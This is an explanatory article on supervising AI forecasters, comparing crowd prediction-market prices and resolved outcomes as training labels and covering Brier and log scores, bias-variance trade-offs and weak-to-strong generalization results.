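# Supervising AI forecasters that may predict better than the people who label their training data

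## What forecasters are trained on and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing evidence, where no fixed statistical model is enough on its own. Typical subjects are elections, wars and product launches. The most common type of question, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses, has a yes-or-no answer that nobody knows when the forecast is made but that will later be known conclusively. People have long made such forecasts, some of them in tournaments with public scores. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also trained language models to make them.

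An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that reads a question and returns a probability. Its supervisor consists of the people who train it and the procedures they use to grade its answers. The supervisor has to provide a signal that improves the probabilities, which becomes harder once the model may already forecast better than the people training it.

### One question from June 2026

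Polymarket is a prediction market website where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract price of 11 cents on the dollar means that traders collectively put the chance at about 11%. One of its questions in 2026 was "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used this question to test AI forecasters and published the full record of two models working on it.

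The question was dated 11 June, so a forecaster could use only information that was public by then. The resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer) required Trump to be physically present and negotiating for the United States at an in-person meeting that became public. Talks through mediators did not count. The deadline was 30 June, which made the horizon (the time from forecast to answer) nineteen days. The crowd's forecast was 0.11. No such meeting took place, so the question resolved No.

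Someone has to decide whether to record each outcome as a 1 or a 0, and detailed criteria like these make disputes less likely. In the same month, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a contract on peace with Iran was in dispute because it required a "permanent" peace and the agreement was an interim one.

The first of the two models was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model that Afifi and colleagues had trained on about 2,100 other questions. It works in a loop of up to ten turns. In each turn it writes its reasoning, gives a provisional probability and calls a tool, such as a web search or a page reader, then gets the result in the next turn. The test was a backtest, meaning the question's answer was already on record, so a filter blocked pages with information from after 11 June.

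The model started at a probability of 0.15 because Trump had pulled out of the earlier nuclear deal and relations were bad. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to read. For several turns it reasoned as though the 2024 US election had not yet happened, and its probability fell to 0.08. Its last search found an Al Jazeera article from 21 April 2026 reporting that the two countries were negotiating a new agreement, and the probability rose to 0.75. After reading a summary of the article and rechecking the criteria, the model concluded that the talks ran through intermediaries and that nobody had announced a meeting that Trump would attend, and it submitted 0.20.

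Claude Opus 4.5, with the same search budget, got nothing from two of its three searches. It relied on a report of indirect talks in Oman in February and submitted 0.35. (The Qwen run came from a version of the test in which the model could look up the market price. It never did.)

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an information gap, where a forecaster of this kind fails to find evidence that was public on the day, from a reporting gap, where it reports a probability that the evidence it has does not support. Claude's run has an information gap because Claude never saw the April article. The jump to 0.75 in the other run looks like a reporting gap that lasted one turn.

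### The two labels

To train a forecaster, the supervisor needs a label, which is a number to treat as the right answer. The Iran question has two possible labels. One is the crowd probability, 0.11. The other is the outcome label, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The event did not happen, so the outcome label is 0.

Ideally, a forecaster would be trained on the chance of the event as things stood on the question date, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the hidden probability. The paper's example is a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would bring a spacecraft back from orbit by the following June, with an imagined test flight in between. Suppose the test has a 60% chance of going well, and SpaceX then has an 80% chance of bringing the spacecraft back if the test goes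 well and a 30% chance if it goes badly. The hidden probability in December is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. SpaceX succeeded in March 2024, so the outcome label is 1. Training on that label alone pushes the model towards a forecast of 100%, which would have been overconfident in December.

Unlike the outcome, which is either 0 or 1, the crowd probability can lie anywhere in between. On a single question, it is therefore often much closer to the true probability of 0.60, which nobody ever observes. But it is an estimate made by people, who can misread the evidence, and it can be badly off in a market with few traders.

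The hidden probability also depends on whose information counts. Someone in Trump's scheduling office on 11 June might have put the chance of a meeting near zero, or near one. The most useful reading is the one Ye and colleagues use, which conditions on everything public at the forecast date. The target is then the best probability anyone could have reached from that information.

### Scoring a forecast

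The usual score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. On the Iran question the crowd scores 0.11² ≈ 0.01, the trained Qwen model 0.20² = 0.04 and Claude 0.35² ≈ 0.12. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared differences for every possible answer. This doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast, so scores run from 0 to 2. Ye and colleagues use the same convention on test questions with about eight options on average, so their trained model's score of 0.626 is much better than a score of 0.626 would be on the scale used here.

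The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Claude's forecast of 0.35 on Iran left 0.65 for No, so with natural logarithms its score is ln 0.65 ≈ −0.43, against −0.22 for the Qwen model. The Brier and log scores diverge near certainty. If an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score (0.980 to 0.998) but takes the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, and a forecast of 1 has no finite log score. In practice people set a minimum probability; Ye and colleagues use 0.001.

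Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Many natural-looking scores lack this property, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of q has an expected difference of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1. A forecaster scored this way should therefore report 100% for any event it thinks is more likely than not.

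A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is different from scoring well. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not a single one. To measure it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and compares each bin's average forecast with how often its events occurred. The average gap is the expected calibration error.

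Calibration is also easy to achieve. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who gives every question a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster gives 0.5 to 50 questions, of which 25 resolve Yes, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 resolve Yes. This forecaster is equally calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is due to discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibration in Context* gives the general formula, in which the average score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves.

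### What one outcome can reveal

Suppose an event has true probability p and the forecast is q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the squared difference between the forecast q and the true probability p. It is zero only when q = p, and *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses this to show that the Brier score is proper. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes how other proper scores also split into a part that depends only on the event and a penalty for missing the ideal forecast. For the log score, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler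 divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Now let p be 0.7, and compare a forecaster who says 0.7 with one who says 0.9.

| | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (7 times in 10) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Event does not happen (3 times in 10) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The forecast of 0.7 is exactly right and has the better expected score, but the event happens seven times in ten, and each time the overconfident forecast scores better. The 0.7 forecast scores better the other three times, but that isn't evidence of its quality either, because the lower forecast always scores better on a No, whatever the true probability was. The Iran question resolved No, so the crowd's 0.11 beat both models. It would have done so even if the true probability had been 0.35, exactly as Claude forecast. The 0.04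 difference in expected score shows up reliably only in an average over many questions.

The p(1 − p) term also means that scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. The term is 0.25 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.09 for one with probability 0.1. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90. The market scored 0.189 on these questions and 0.232 on the subset priced between 0.30 and 0.70. Without access to the price, their trained model averaged 0.254 on the full set and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.256. They report this as a win over the frontier models, but the margin is narrow, and a forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, better than both models.

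### From score to training signal

Reinforcement learning uses such a score to improve a model. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the model's internal weights makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Afifi and colleagues used one minus the Brier score as the reward, so on a question that resolves No, a forecast of 0.20 earns 0.96 and a forecast of 0.35 earns about 0.88. The model made eight separate attempts at each training question, and the update favoured the attempts that did better than the group. The update reinforces the whole chain of steps the model took to reach its forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on the same idea, treats the model's search queries as actions and the text they return as observations.

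Each outcome pulls the forecast towards 0 or 1. But if the model is trained on many questions that look alike to it, and 70% of them resolve Yes, the upward and downward pulls balance at a forecast of 0.7. For a forecast q, the slope of the squared error is 2(q − outcome), where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If a fraction p of the questions resolve Yes, the slope averages 2(q − p), which is zero when q = p. Choosing a reward that keeps this balance in practice takes some care.

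The method improves forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model purely on outcomes, which cut its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. To find where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that their model had collected before and after training, then had several models forecast from each collection. Using the articles collected after training lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, using the same articles, lowered it by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at turning evidence into a probability.

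### When the supervisor is the weaker forecaster

In most kinds of training, a person can grade an answer by looking at it. This is hard to do with forecasts, and harder now that AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professional forecasters were ahead of the top bots, but by a margin far from statistically significant.

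Suppose the model forecasts 0.20 and its supervisor thinks 0.35. If the supervisor's errors are usually larger, replacing the model's number with the supervisor's will increase (q − p)² on average. A small shift towards 0.35 might still help if the two tend to make different mistakes, but the supervisor can't tell from the forecast itself whether it would help in this case. Reading the reasoning is of limited help, because a reader can see that the Qwen model was confused about the 2024 election but not whether 0.20 was too high or too low. The reward of 0.96 did not take the confusion into account.

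Recording an outcome takes much less skill than predicting it, so a supervisor with enough questions can use outcomes to correct a forecaster that no person could correct by judgment alone. Someone who could not tell on 11 June whether 0.20 or 0.35 was the better forecast could still establish in July that no meeting had taken place. Turtel and colleagues base their method on this, using outcomes that become known over time as labels so that nobody has to annotate anything.

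Scoring forecasters well requires enough questions with known outcomes, and some outcomes take years to arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes asking two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a record of being among the most accurate people, said 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may share a mistake, and the answer won't be known for fourteen years. Other outcomes arrive on time but too rarely. As Lee and colleagues point out, the United States elects a president only once every four years, and no two of those elections are much alike.

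Some questions never produce an outcome. If someone asks how a Democratic victory would change the odds of a stock market crash, and the Democrats lose, the forecast can't be scored. Causal questions are even harder to score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a bad economy might both elect the Democrats and persist afterwards, so even a full record of what happened would not show what their victory caused.

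A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists feedback between published forecasts and their outcomes among the problems that still need methods. If a trusted forecaster gives a bank a 60% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money. If the withdrawals make the bank fail, training on the outcome label will reward the forecast for a failure it helped cause.

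## Choosing the training label: crowd probabilities, outcomes or both

The Iran question's two labels, 0.11 from the traders and 0 from the outcome, are prone to different errors. Outcomes scatter widely around the true probabilities but match them on average. Crowd probabilities scatter less, but if traders in a given type of market share a bias, averaging more of their prices won't remove it.

Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcome and market rewards as a tradeoff between variance (random scatter) and bias (a consistent lean). They attribute errors in market prices to low liquidity (too little trading), herding and participants' mistakes.

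### How many comparable events it takes

Suppose a supervisor has N comparable past events, each with a true probability of 0.3, and wants to estimate that probability from the labels. Each outcome has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average of N outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/N.

The supervisor could average the crowd probabilities instead. Suppose they are 0.05 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected squared error of their average is then 0.05² + 0.1²/N, or 0.0025 + 0.01/N. This equals the error from averaging outcomes, 0.21/N, when 0.20/N = 0.0025, which gives N = 80.

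| Comparable events | Squared error from outcomes | Squared error from the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0035 |
| 80 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |

These errors are in the same units as the (q − p)² term of the Brier score, so they show how much worse a model would score if it forecast the average of its labels.

The calculation assumes that all N events have the same true probability, that the model treats them alike, and that their outcomes are independent. Forty questions about seats in one election count for far fewer than forty independent questions, because a single polling error can flip many of them together. The crowd's scatter must be independent too. If traders misread the same piece of news in every market, the mistake behaves like bias.

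In general, the break-even point is N = (p(1 − p) − s²)/b², where b is the crowd's bias and s is its scatter. Because the bias is squared, halving it quadruples the break-even point if p and s stay the same. A bias of 0.025 would raise the break-even point from 80 to 320, and a bias of 0.1 would lower it to 20.

Real markets can be biased by more than 0.05. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares prediction-market prices with how often the events happened. It estimates that when a political contract trades at 70 cents a week before the answer is known, the event has about an 83% chance of happening. With a bias of 0.13 and the same scatter as before, outcomes become the better label once there are about eight comparable events. The bias depends on the subject and the horizon. At long horizons, prices in every subject are too close to 50 cents, so likely events are priced too low and unlikely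 ones too high. A supervisor who has measured this bias can correct the prices before using them as labels, but measuring it requires outcomes.

The same trade-off appears in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities instead of the correct answers. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) analyses it in terms of bias and variance. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews later work which found that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one with the most correct answers. For example, the price of the 70-cent contract is on the right side but is still 13 points off as a label.

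### When similar events are few

Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of a version of their SpaceX example. The simulated crowd estimates, with some error, the probability of a good test flight and the probabilities of success after a good one and after a bad one. Part of the error is the same in every trial and represents mistakes that all forecasters share. The rest is redrawn for each trial and represents chance differences in who takes part. The crowd then correctly combines its three estimates into one forecast.

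For each N, they averaged the crowd forecasts from N trials, averaged the N outcomes separately, and measured how far each average was from the hidden probability. The crowd average was closer when N was small and the outcome average when N was large. The larger the shared error, the sooner outcomes became the better label. (Crowd forecasts made after the test flight mostly fell in between.)

They therefore recommend market prices for questions with few similar cases in the training data, and outcomes for questions with many. They picked the noise levels to illustrate the effect, so the simulation can't show how many similar cases real questions need before outcomes become the better label. It is also hard to decide which cases count as similar, for instance whether other countries' presidential elections are similar enough to American ones.

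Their second concern is that outcome labels push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. They take such extreme forecasts as a sign that a model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and they suggest stopping training early. A crowd label of 60% doesn't push forecasts to the extremes, because a forecast of 100% would score badly against it.

### A test with coin flips

Nobody can check a label for a real event against the event's true probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Amit Levy instead created events with known probabilities from a set of school maths problems. Levy kept the problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so a problem with the answer 30 became an event with a 30% chance of happening.

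Levy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways:

- The first version earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer.
- For the second, Levy flipped a weighted coin for each problem, so that an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The model earned more reward the closer it came to the result of the flip.
- The third version earned a reward only for writing its answer in the right format.

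Accuracy here means how often a model gave exactly the original answer. After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time and the format-only model about 67.5%. Of the first two coin-flip runs, one scored close to the format-only model and the other close to the model trained on true answers, depending on how the coins fell. Levy therefore repeated the coin-flip training several times. Accuracy averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs.

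The gap between true probabilities and sampled outcomes is about four standard deviations. Levy also concludes that the noise usually does harm, because the coin-flip models did worse than the model with no information about the answers. That difference is only one standard deviation, so the evidence for harm is much weaker.

The test also puts outcomes at a disadvantage in two ways. First, it compares them with the exact probabilities, whereas a real supervisor has only the crowd's estimates. This is equivalent to setting the crowd's bias and scatter to zero in the calculation above, in which case no number of outcomes could match the crowd. Second, it counts a model as wrong for answering 29 when the truth is 30, although the same error in a forecast would add only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

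### Training on 512 market prices

Because of this result, Levy trained models on real market prices. The training set was the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, each labelled with its current price. The models saw each question once, along with its rules and a few paragraphs of news that another AI system had summarised. The reward was the log score a forecast would get on average if the market price were the true probability, with a floor of −5.

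| Model | Score at start | Score at end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained | −0.62 | |

All three sizes improved and ended up ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. The differences between the sizes were within the noise. Levy attributes this to the news summaries holding every model back. One summary included the false claim that missile strikes had already settled a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire, and the trained model forecast 100% while the market was trading at 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models.

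These scores measure agreement with the market. They show that a small model can learn to approximate prices from a few hundred examples, in two to three hours on a single high-end chip. Its forecasts may also have become more accurate, but that depends on how accurate the prices were. Levy assumes they were accurate, on the grounds that prediction markets are the best available source of calibrated probabilities.

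The model's search results can also contain the public price, which gives away the label. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that 8 of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of these affected the scores above. They could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, which is less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude.

Levy had tried outcome labels earlier, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. They came to answer 50% to every question, which Levy attributed to noise in the outcomes. But these runs also used different questions and a different source of information from the price-trained runs, so the labels may not explain the failure.

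The reward normalisation used in both the coin-flip and the Wikipedia runs further weakens the comparison. Other researchers have since shown that it harms calibration, and Levy writes in the October 2026 note that this undermines the thesis's outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues improved a larger model using outcomes alone, so noisy labels do not by themselves prevent learning.

### Both labels on the same questions

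A fairer comparison changes only the label. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* using a calibrator, a small model that reads a question and another model's forecast and returns a corrected forecast. They trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts from two models.

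| Training label | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.146 | 0.157 |
| Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| Crowd only | 0.125 | 0.137 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.126 | 0.136 |

The calibrator helped a good deal, but the choice of label made little difference, no more than the variation between training runs. Crowd labels seemed to help the calibrator tell likely events from unlikely ones. With Claude's forecasts, it ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 74.4% of the time, up from 72.9%.

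The comparison probably makes crowd labels look better than they are. Dai and colleagues wanted the calibrator to learn how much people disagreed, so they used a distribution of forecasts as the crowd label. Polymarket has no individual forecasts to collect, so they used the market's prices from its opening to its close instead. Late prices reflect news that nobody had when the market opened, so the label partly reveals the outcome.

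They also corrupted the crowd labels on purpose, while still training the calibrator on both the crowd labels and outcomes. Replacing half of the crowd forecasts with random numbers raised the Brier score on Claude's forecasts from 0.126 to 0.144. Pulling every crowd forecast halfway towards 0.5 raised it to 0.157, which is worse than using no calibrator, so including outcomes did not cancel the bias.

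Dai and colleagues call these stress tests and do not consider them realistic. But the price of the 70-cent political contract is about two fifths closer to 0.5 than its true chance of about 83%, and two fifths is not far from half. The direction of the bias also matters. Because 83% of the test questions resolved No, adding 0.1 to every crowd forecast worsened the score to 0.137, while subtracting 0.1 did no harm.

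### Selecting by outcome, close to the crowd

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early way of combining crowd probabilities and outcomes. They had two language models write many forecasts with reasoning for each training question. They then trained GPT-4 on selected forecasts that had a better Brier score than the crowd and were within 0.15 of the crowd probability. GPT-4 learned to imitate the reasoning in these forecasts, but to give the average of the selected forecast and the crowd probability.

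Suppose the crowd gave an event a probability of 0.60. If the event happened, forecasts above 0.60 and up to 0.75 pass, and a forecast of 0.70 becomes a target of 0.65. If it did not happen, forecasts from 0.45 up to 0.60 pass. The outcome determines whether the target moves above or below the crowd's probability, and the crowd's probability limits the move to 0.075.

Halawi and colleagues added the limit and the averaging because selecting by outcome alone can make a model overconfident. A little overconfidence remains. If the crowd's 0.60 is exactly right and every selected forecast is at the limit, the target is 0.675 six times in ten and 0.525 four times in ten, which averages 0.615 rather than 0.60.

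Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed, and the training used the 6,000 most recent of these. The complete system, which also searched for news and averaged several forecasts, scored 0.179 with the trained model and 0.186 without it, while the crowd scored 0.149. Those models are long out of date, but the rule is still a clear example of using outcomes to correct the crowd's probabilities in small steps.

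### A penalty for leaving the market

Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for the outcome while subtracting a penalty for moving away from the market price. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reward is the log score, the divergence is taken from the price to the forecast, and the penalty has weight λ, the arithmetic simplifies. The model is in effect training on a single blended label:

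(outcome + λ × price) / (1 + λ)

For the Iran question with λ = 1, the label would be (0 + 0.11)/2 = 0.055.

In the example with 80 comparable events, an equal blend cuts the expected squared error to about 0.0013, half the error from either label alone. This assumes that the scatter in the prices is unrelated to the luck in the outcomes. The blend keeps half the crowd's bias, or 0.025, so outcomes alone do better beyond about 250 events. The penalty should therefore shrink as comparable events accumulate.

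A supervisor rarely knows the crowd's bias, so they have to choose how much weight to give the crowd by trial and error on questions held back from training. The weight may not need to be exact. Dai and colleagues varied the weight on the crowd from a tenth of the weight on outcomes to ten times as much, and the Brier score on Claude's forecasts stayed between 0.125 and 0.127. However, their crowd labels were unusually accurate, and their results with damaged labels show that the choice of weight quickly starts to matter when the labels are worse.

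### Allowing for thin markets

A price set by a few traders is a noisy label. Halawi and colleagues dropped questions with few forecasts or little trading, and Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 of trading volume. Lee and colleagues suggest instead keeping thinly traded markets in the training set but giving their prices less weight in the penalty.

Trading volume is a better guide to the random error in prices than to their bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures how far prices on Kalshi, another prediction market, are compressed towards 50%. A score of 1 means no compression, and higher scores mean more. In political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts scored 1.74 and single-contract trades 1.19. Weighting prices by the money traded could therefore give the most influence to the most distorted ones. A supervisor would do better to set the weights by checking each subject's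 prices against past outcomes.

### Giving the model the price

Developers can also give the model the market price as an input and use the outcome as the label. This keeps the label unbiased and lets the model learn when prices tend to be wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest also including information about the market's reliability.

The market price is hard to improve on, however. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested models that predicted outcomes from trading data, including the latest price, the volume and the time remaining. The test covered 120 markets at three stages, the last of them 24 hours before settlement. None of the models had a better Brier or log score than the latest price alone.

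A model that sees the market price can earn most of the available reward by copying it, which teaches it little about finding and weighing evidence. It may then do badly on questions that have no market. Afifi and colleagues avoided this by hiding the price-lookup tools during training, so the model could earn reward only through research and prior knowledge.

Another option is to leave the crowd's probability out of training and combine it with the model's finished forecast. Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. This improved the score from the crowd's 0.149 to 0.146. Averaging helps anyone who needs the best available forecast now, but it doesn't train the model.

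### Matching the label to the question

Outcomes suit questions that recur often and resolve quickly, such as whether a company's quarterly profit will beat expectations or whether monthly inflation will rise. A supervisor can collect hundreds of these, far more than are needed for outcomes to be better labels than crowd probabilities when the crowd has a sizeable bias. The questions should come from many different months, because five hundred companies reporting in the same quarter are all affected by the same economic conditions.

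Crowd probabilities suit rare events with heavily traded markets, such as a presidential election or a ceasefire in a major war, because there are few comparable cases and a single outcome reveals little about how likely the event was. Prices in political markets tend to sit too close to 50%, so the supervisor should correct them first. The training label can still give the outcome a small weight. A crowd price is also the only label available for a question that has not resolved, but a model that learned to match the crowd perfectly would copy its mistakes.

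Many questions fall between these cases, such as whether a particular bill will pass or a particular merger will close. For these questions, which may have a few dozen similar cases and a moderately active market, a blend improves most on either label alone. Both labels are poor for a rare event with a thin market or none, such as a change of leadership in a small company. The outcome is still worth recording, because it can add evidence about a broader class, such as leadership changes in general, if the model learns to treat those cases as alike.

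## Whether crowd labels limit the model to human accuracy

A model trained on crowd forecasts can become more accurate than the crowd. It would get the same score as the crowd if it copied every probability exactly, but training rarely produces an exact copy. When a model learns from thousands of questions, it picks up patterns that hold across many of them, and random errors in the labels tend to cancel out.

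### Errors that average out

Suppose a type of event happens 3% of the time and traders price it at 6% on average. Prices for individual events vary around 6% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, for reasons that aren't in the model's inputs. Training rewards the model for predictions close to the price. Since the model can't predict which events traders will price high and which low, it scores best by answering 6% every time.

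The crowd's expected squared error relative to the true probability is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, while the model's is 0.03² = 0.0009. The model is more accurate than the crowd that labeled its training data, even though it was trained on no outcomes, because the scatter in the crowd's prices averaged out. The bias remains, so even after a million such prices the model would still predict 6% for events that happen 3% of the time.

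Whether an error in the crowd's labels averages out depends on the model's inputs. If traders overprice events that make dramatic headlines, a model given the headlines can learn to overprice those events too, while for a model given only the question, the error is mostly noise.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. A teacher, here the crowd, labels the questions, and a student model trains on the labels. All gaps are average squared differences across questions. Under the conditions below,

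student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The misfit is how much the trained student still disagrees with its teacher. If the teacher's squared error is 0.010 and the misfit is 0.004, the student's squared error is at most 0.006. In square roots, the teacher is typically off by 10 percentage points and the student by at most 7.7.

The theorem has three conditions:

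- The forecasting rules that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two such rules is also one it can learn.
- The true probabilities are in that set.
- Training finds the rule in the set that is closest to the teacher.

The proof is geometric. It treats each forecasting rule as a point, and the distance between two points is the square root of their average squared difference. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher. The straight line from the student to the truth lies inside the set, because the set is convex. If this line made an angle of less than 90 degrees with the line from the student to the teacher, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. That is impossible because the student is already at the nearest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By the law of cosines, the squared distance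 from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. With the numbers above, the student's error is at most 0.010 − 0.004 = 0.006.

In the 6% example, the angle is exactly a right angle. The student can only give the same answer to every question. Its squared disagreement with the prices is 0.04² = 0.0016, and 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009.

### When the guarantee fails

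If the student can reproduce the teacher perfectly, the nearest point is the teacher itself, so the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*). This matters most for forecasting, because a large language model with enough labels can learn very detailed patterns in crowd behaviour.

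The guarantee also weakens quickly if the truth lies outside the set of rules the student can learn. Suppose the best rule in that set is typically one percentage point off. The teacher is 0.10 from the truth, so it could be as much as 0.11 from this best rule. The inequality then puts the student within √(0.11² − 0.004) = 0.09 of the best rule, and so within 0.10 of the truth, which is no better than the teacher. In the worst case, then, an error of one percentage point removes the whole guaranteed gain, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

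Having a limited number of labels adds another error term, which is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving the term takes sixteen times as many labels. Convexity holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but is not guaranteed when it adjusts the whole network.

Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality by having eight small models of different sizes each teach a larger model to predict a chemical property of molecules. All eight students had larger errors than the inequality allows, by about 3% to 19%. The inequality was still useful for choosing between them, since the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest true error. In a simulation, they also swapped the roles of the strong and weak models. The disagreement between student and teacher then matched how much worse the student was. A disagreement of 0.004 can therefore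 mean that the student is better or worse than its teacher, depending on which of the two can represent the truth.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much a simple linear student improves on its teacher. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its gain is the size of the filtered part minus the size of the part of the truth that it can't represent. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the teachers' largest errors. The accuracy of a crowd therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of a model trained on its labels.

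### The version for the log score

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the inequality to a family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes the squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under similar conditions, the student's expected log score is better than the teacher's by at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions.

The guarantee holds only if the divergence runs from the student's forecast to the teacher's, which is the reverse of ordinary training. The direction changes what the student learns. For example, if two events look alike to the student but have prices of 2% and 10%, ordinary training teaches it to forecast the average price, 6%, for both. The reversed version averages the log odds, which gives about 4.5%. The market-price training in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* used the ordinary direction, so the guarantee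 doesn't cover it.

Convexity also fails for the usual output layer, which converts a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such layers, which leaves an error term proportional to 1/√k. With k = 100, they used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, to teach three larger versions. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher on all four text datasets, and students that disagreed more with the teacher did better. The gains were smaller than the misfit, largely because the students couldn't represent the truth. Even when trained on correct labels, they had a sizeable loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound that doesn't need convexity.

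### Students that passed their teachers

This theory grew out of an experiment by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained small "teacher" models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger "student" models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the large model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

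On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share was about 25%, but rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. Students that learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer recovered only about 10%.

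The confidence reward suits tasks with a definite right answer. A forecaster trained this way would tend to push a well-judged 60% towards 100%.

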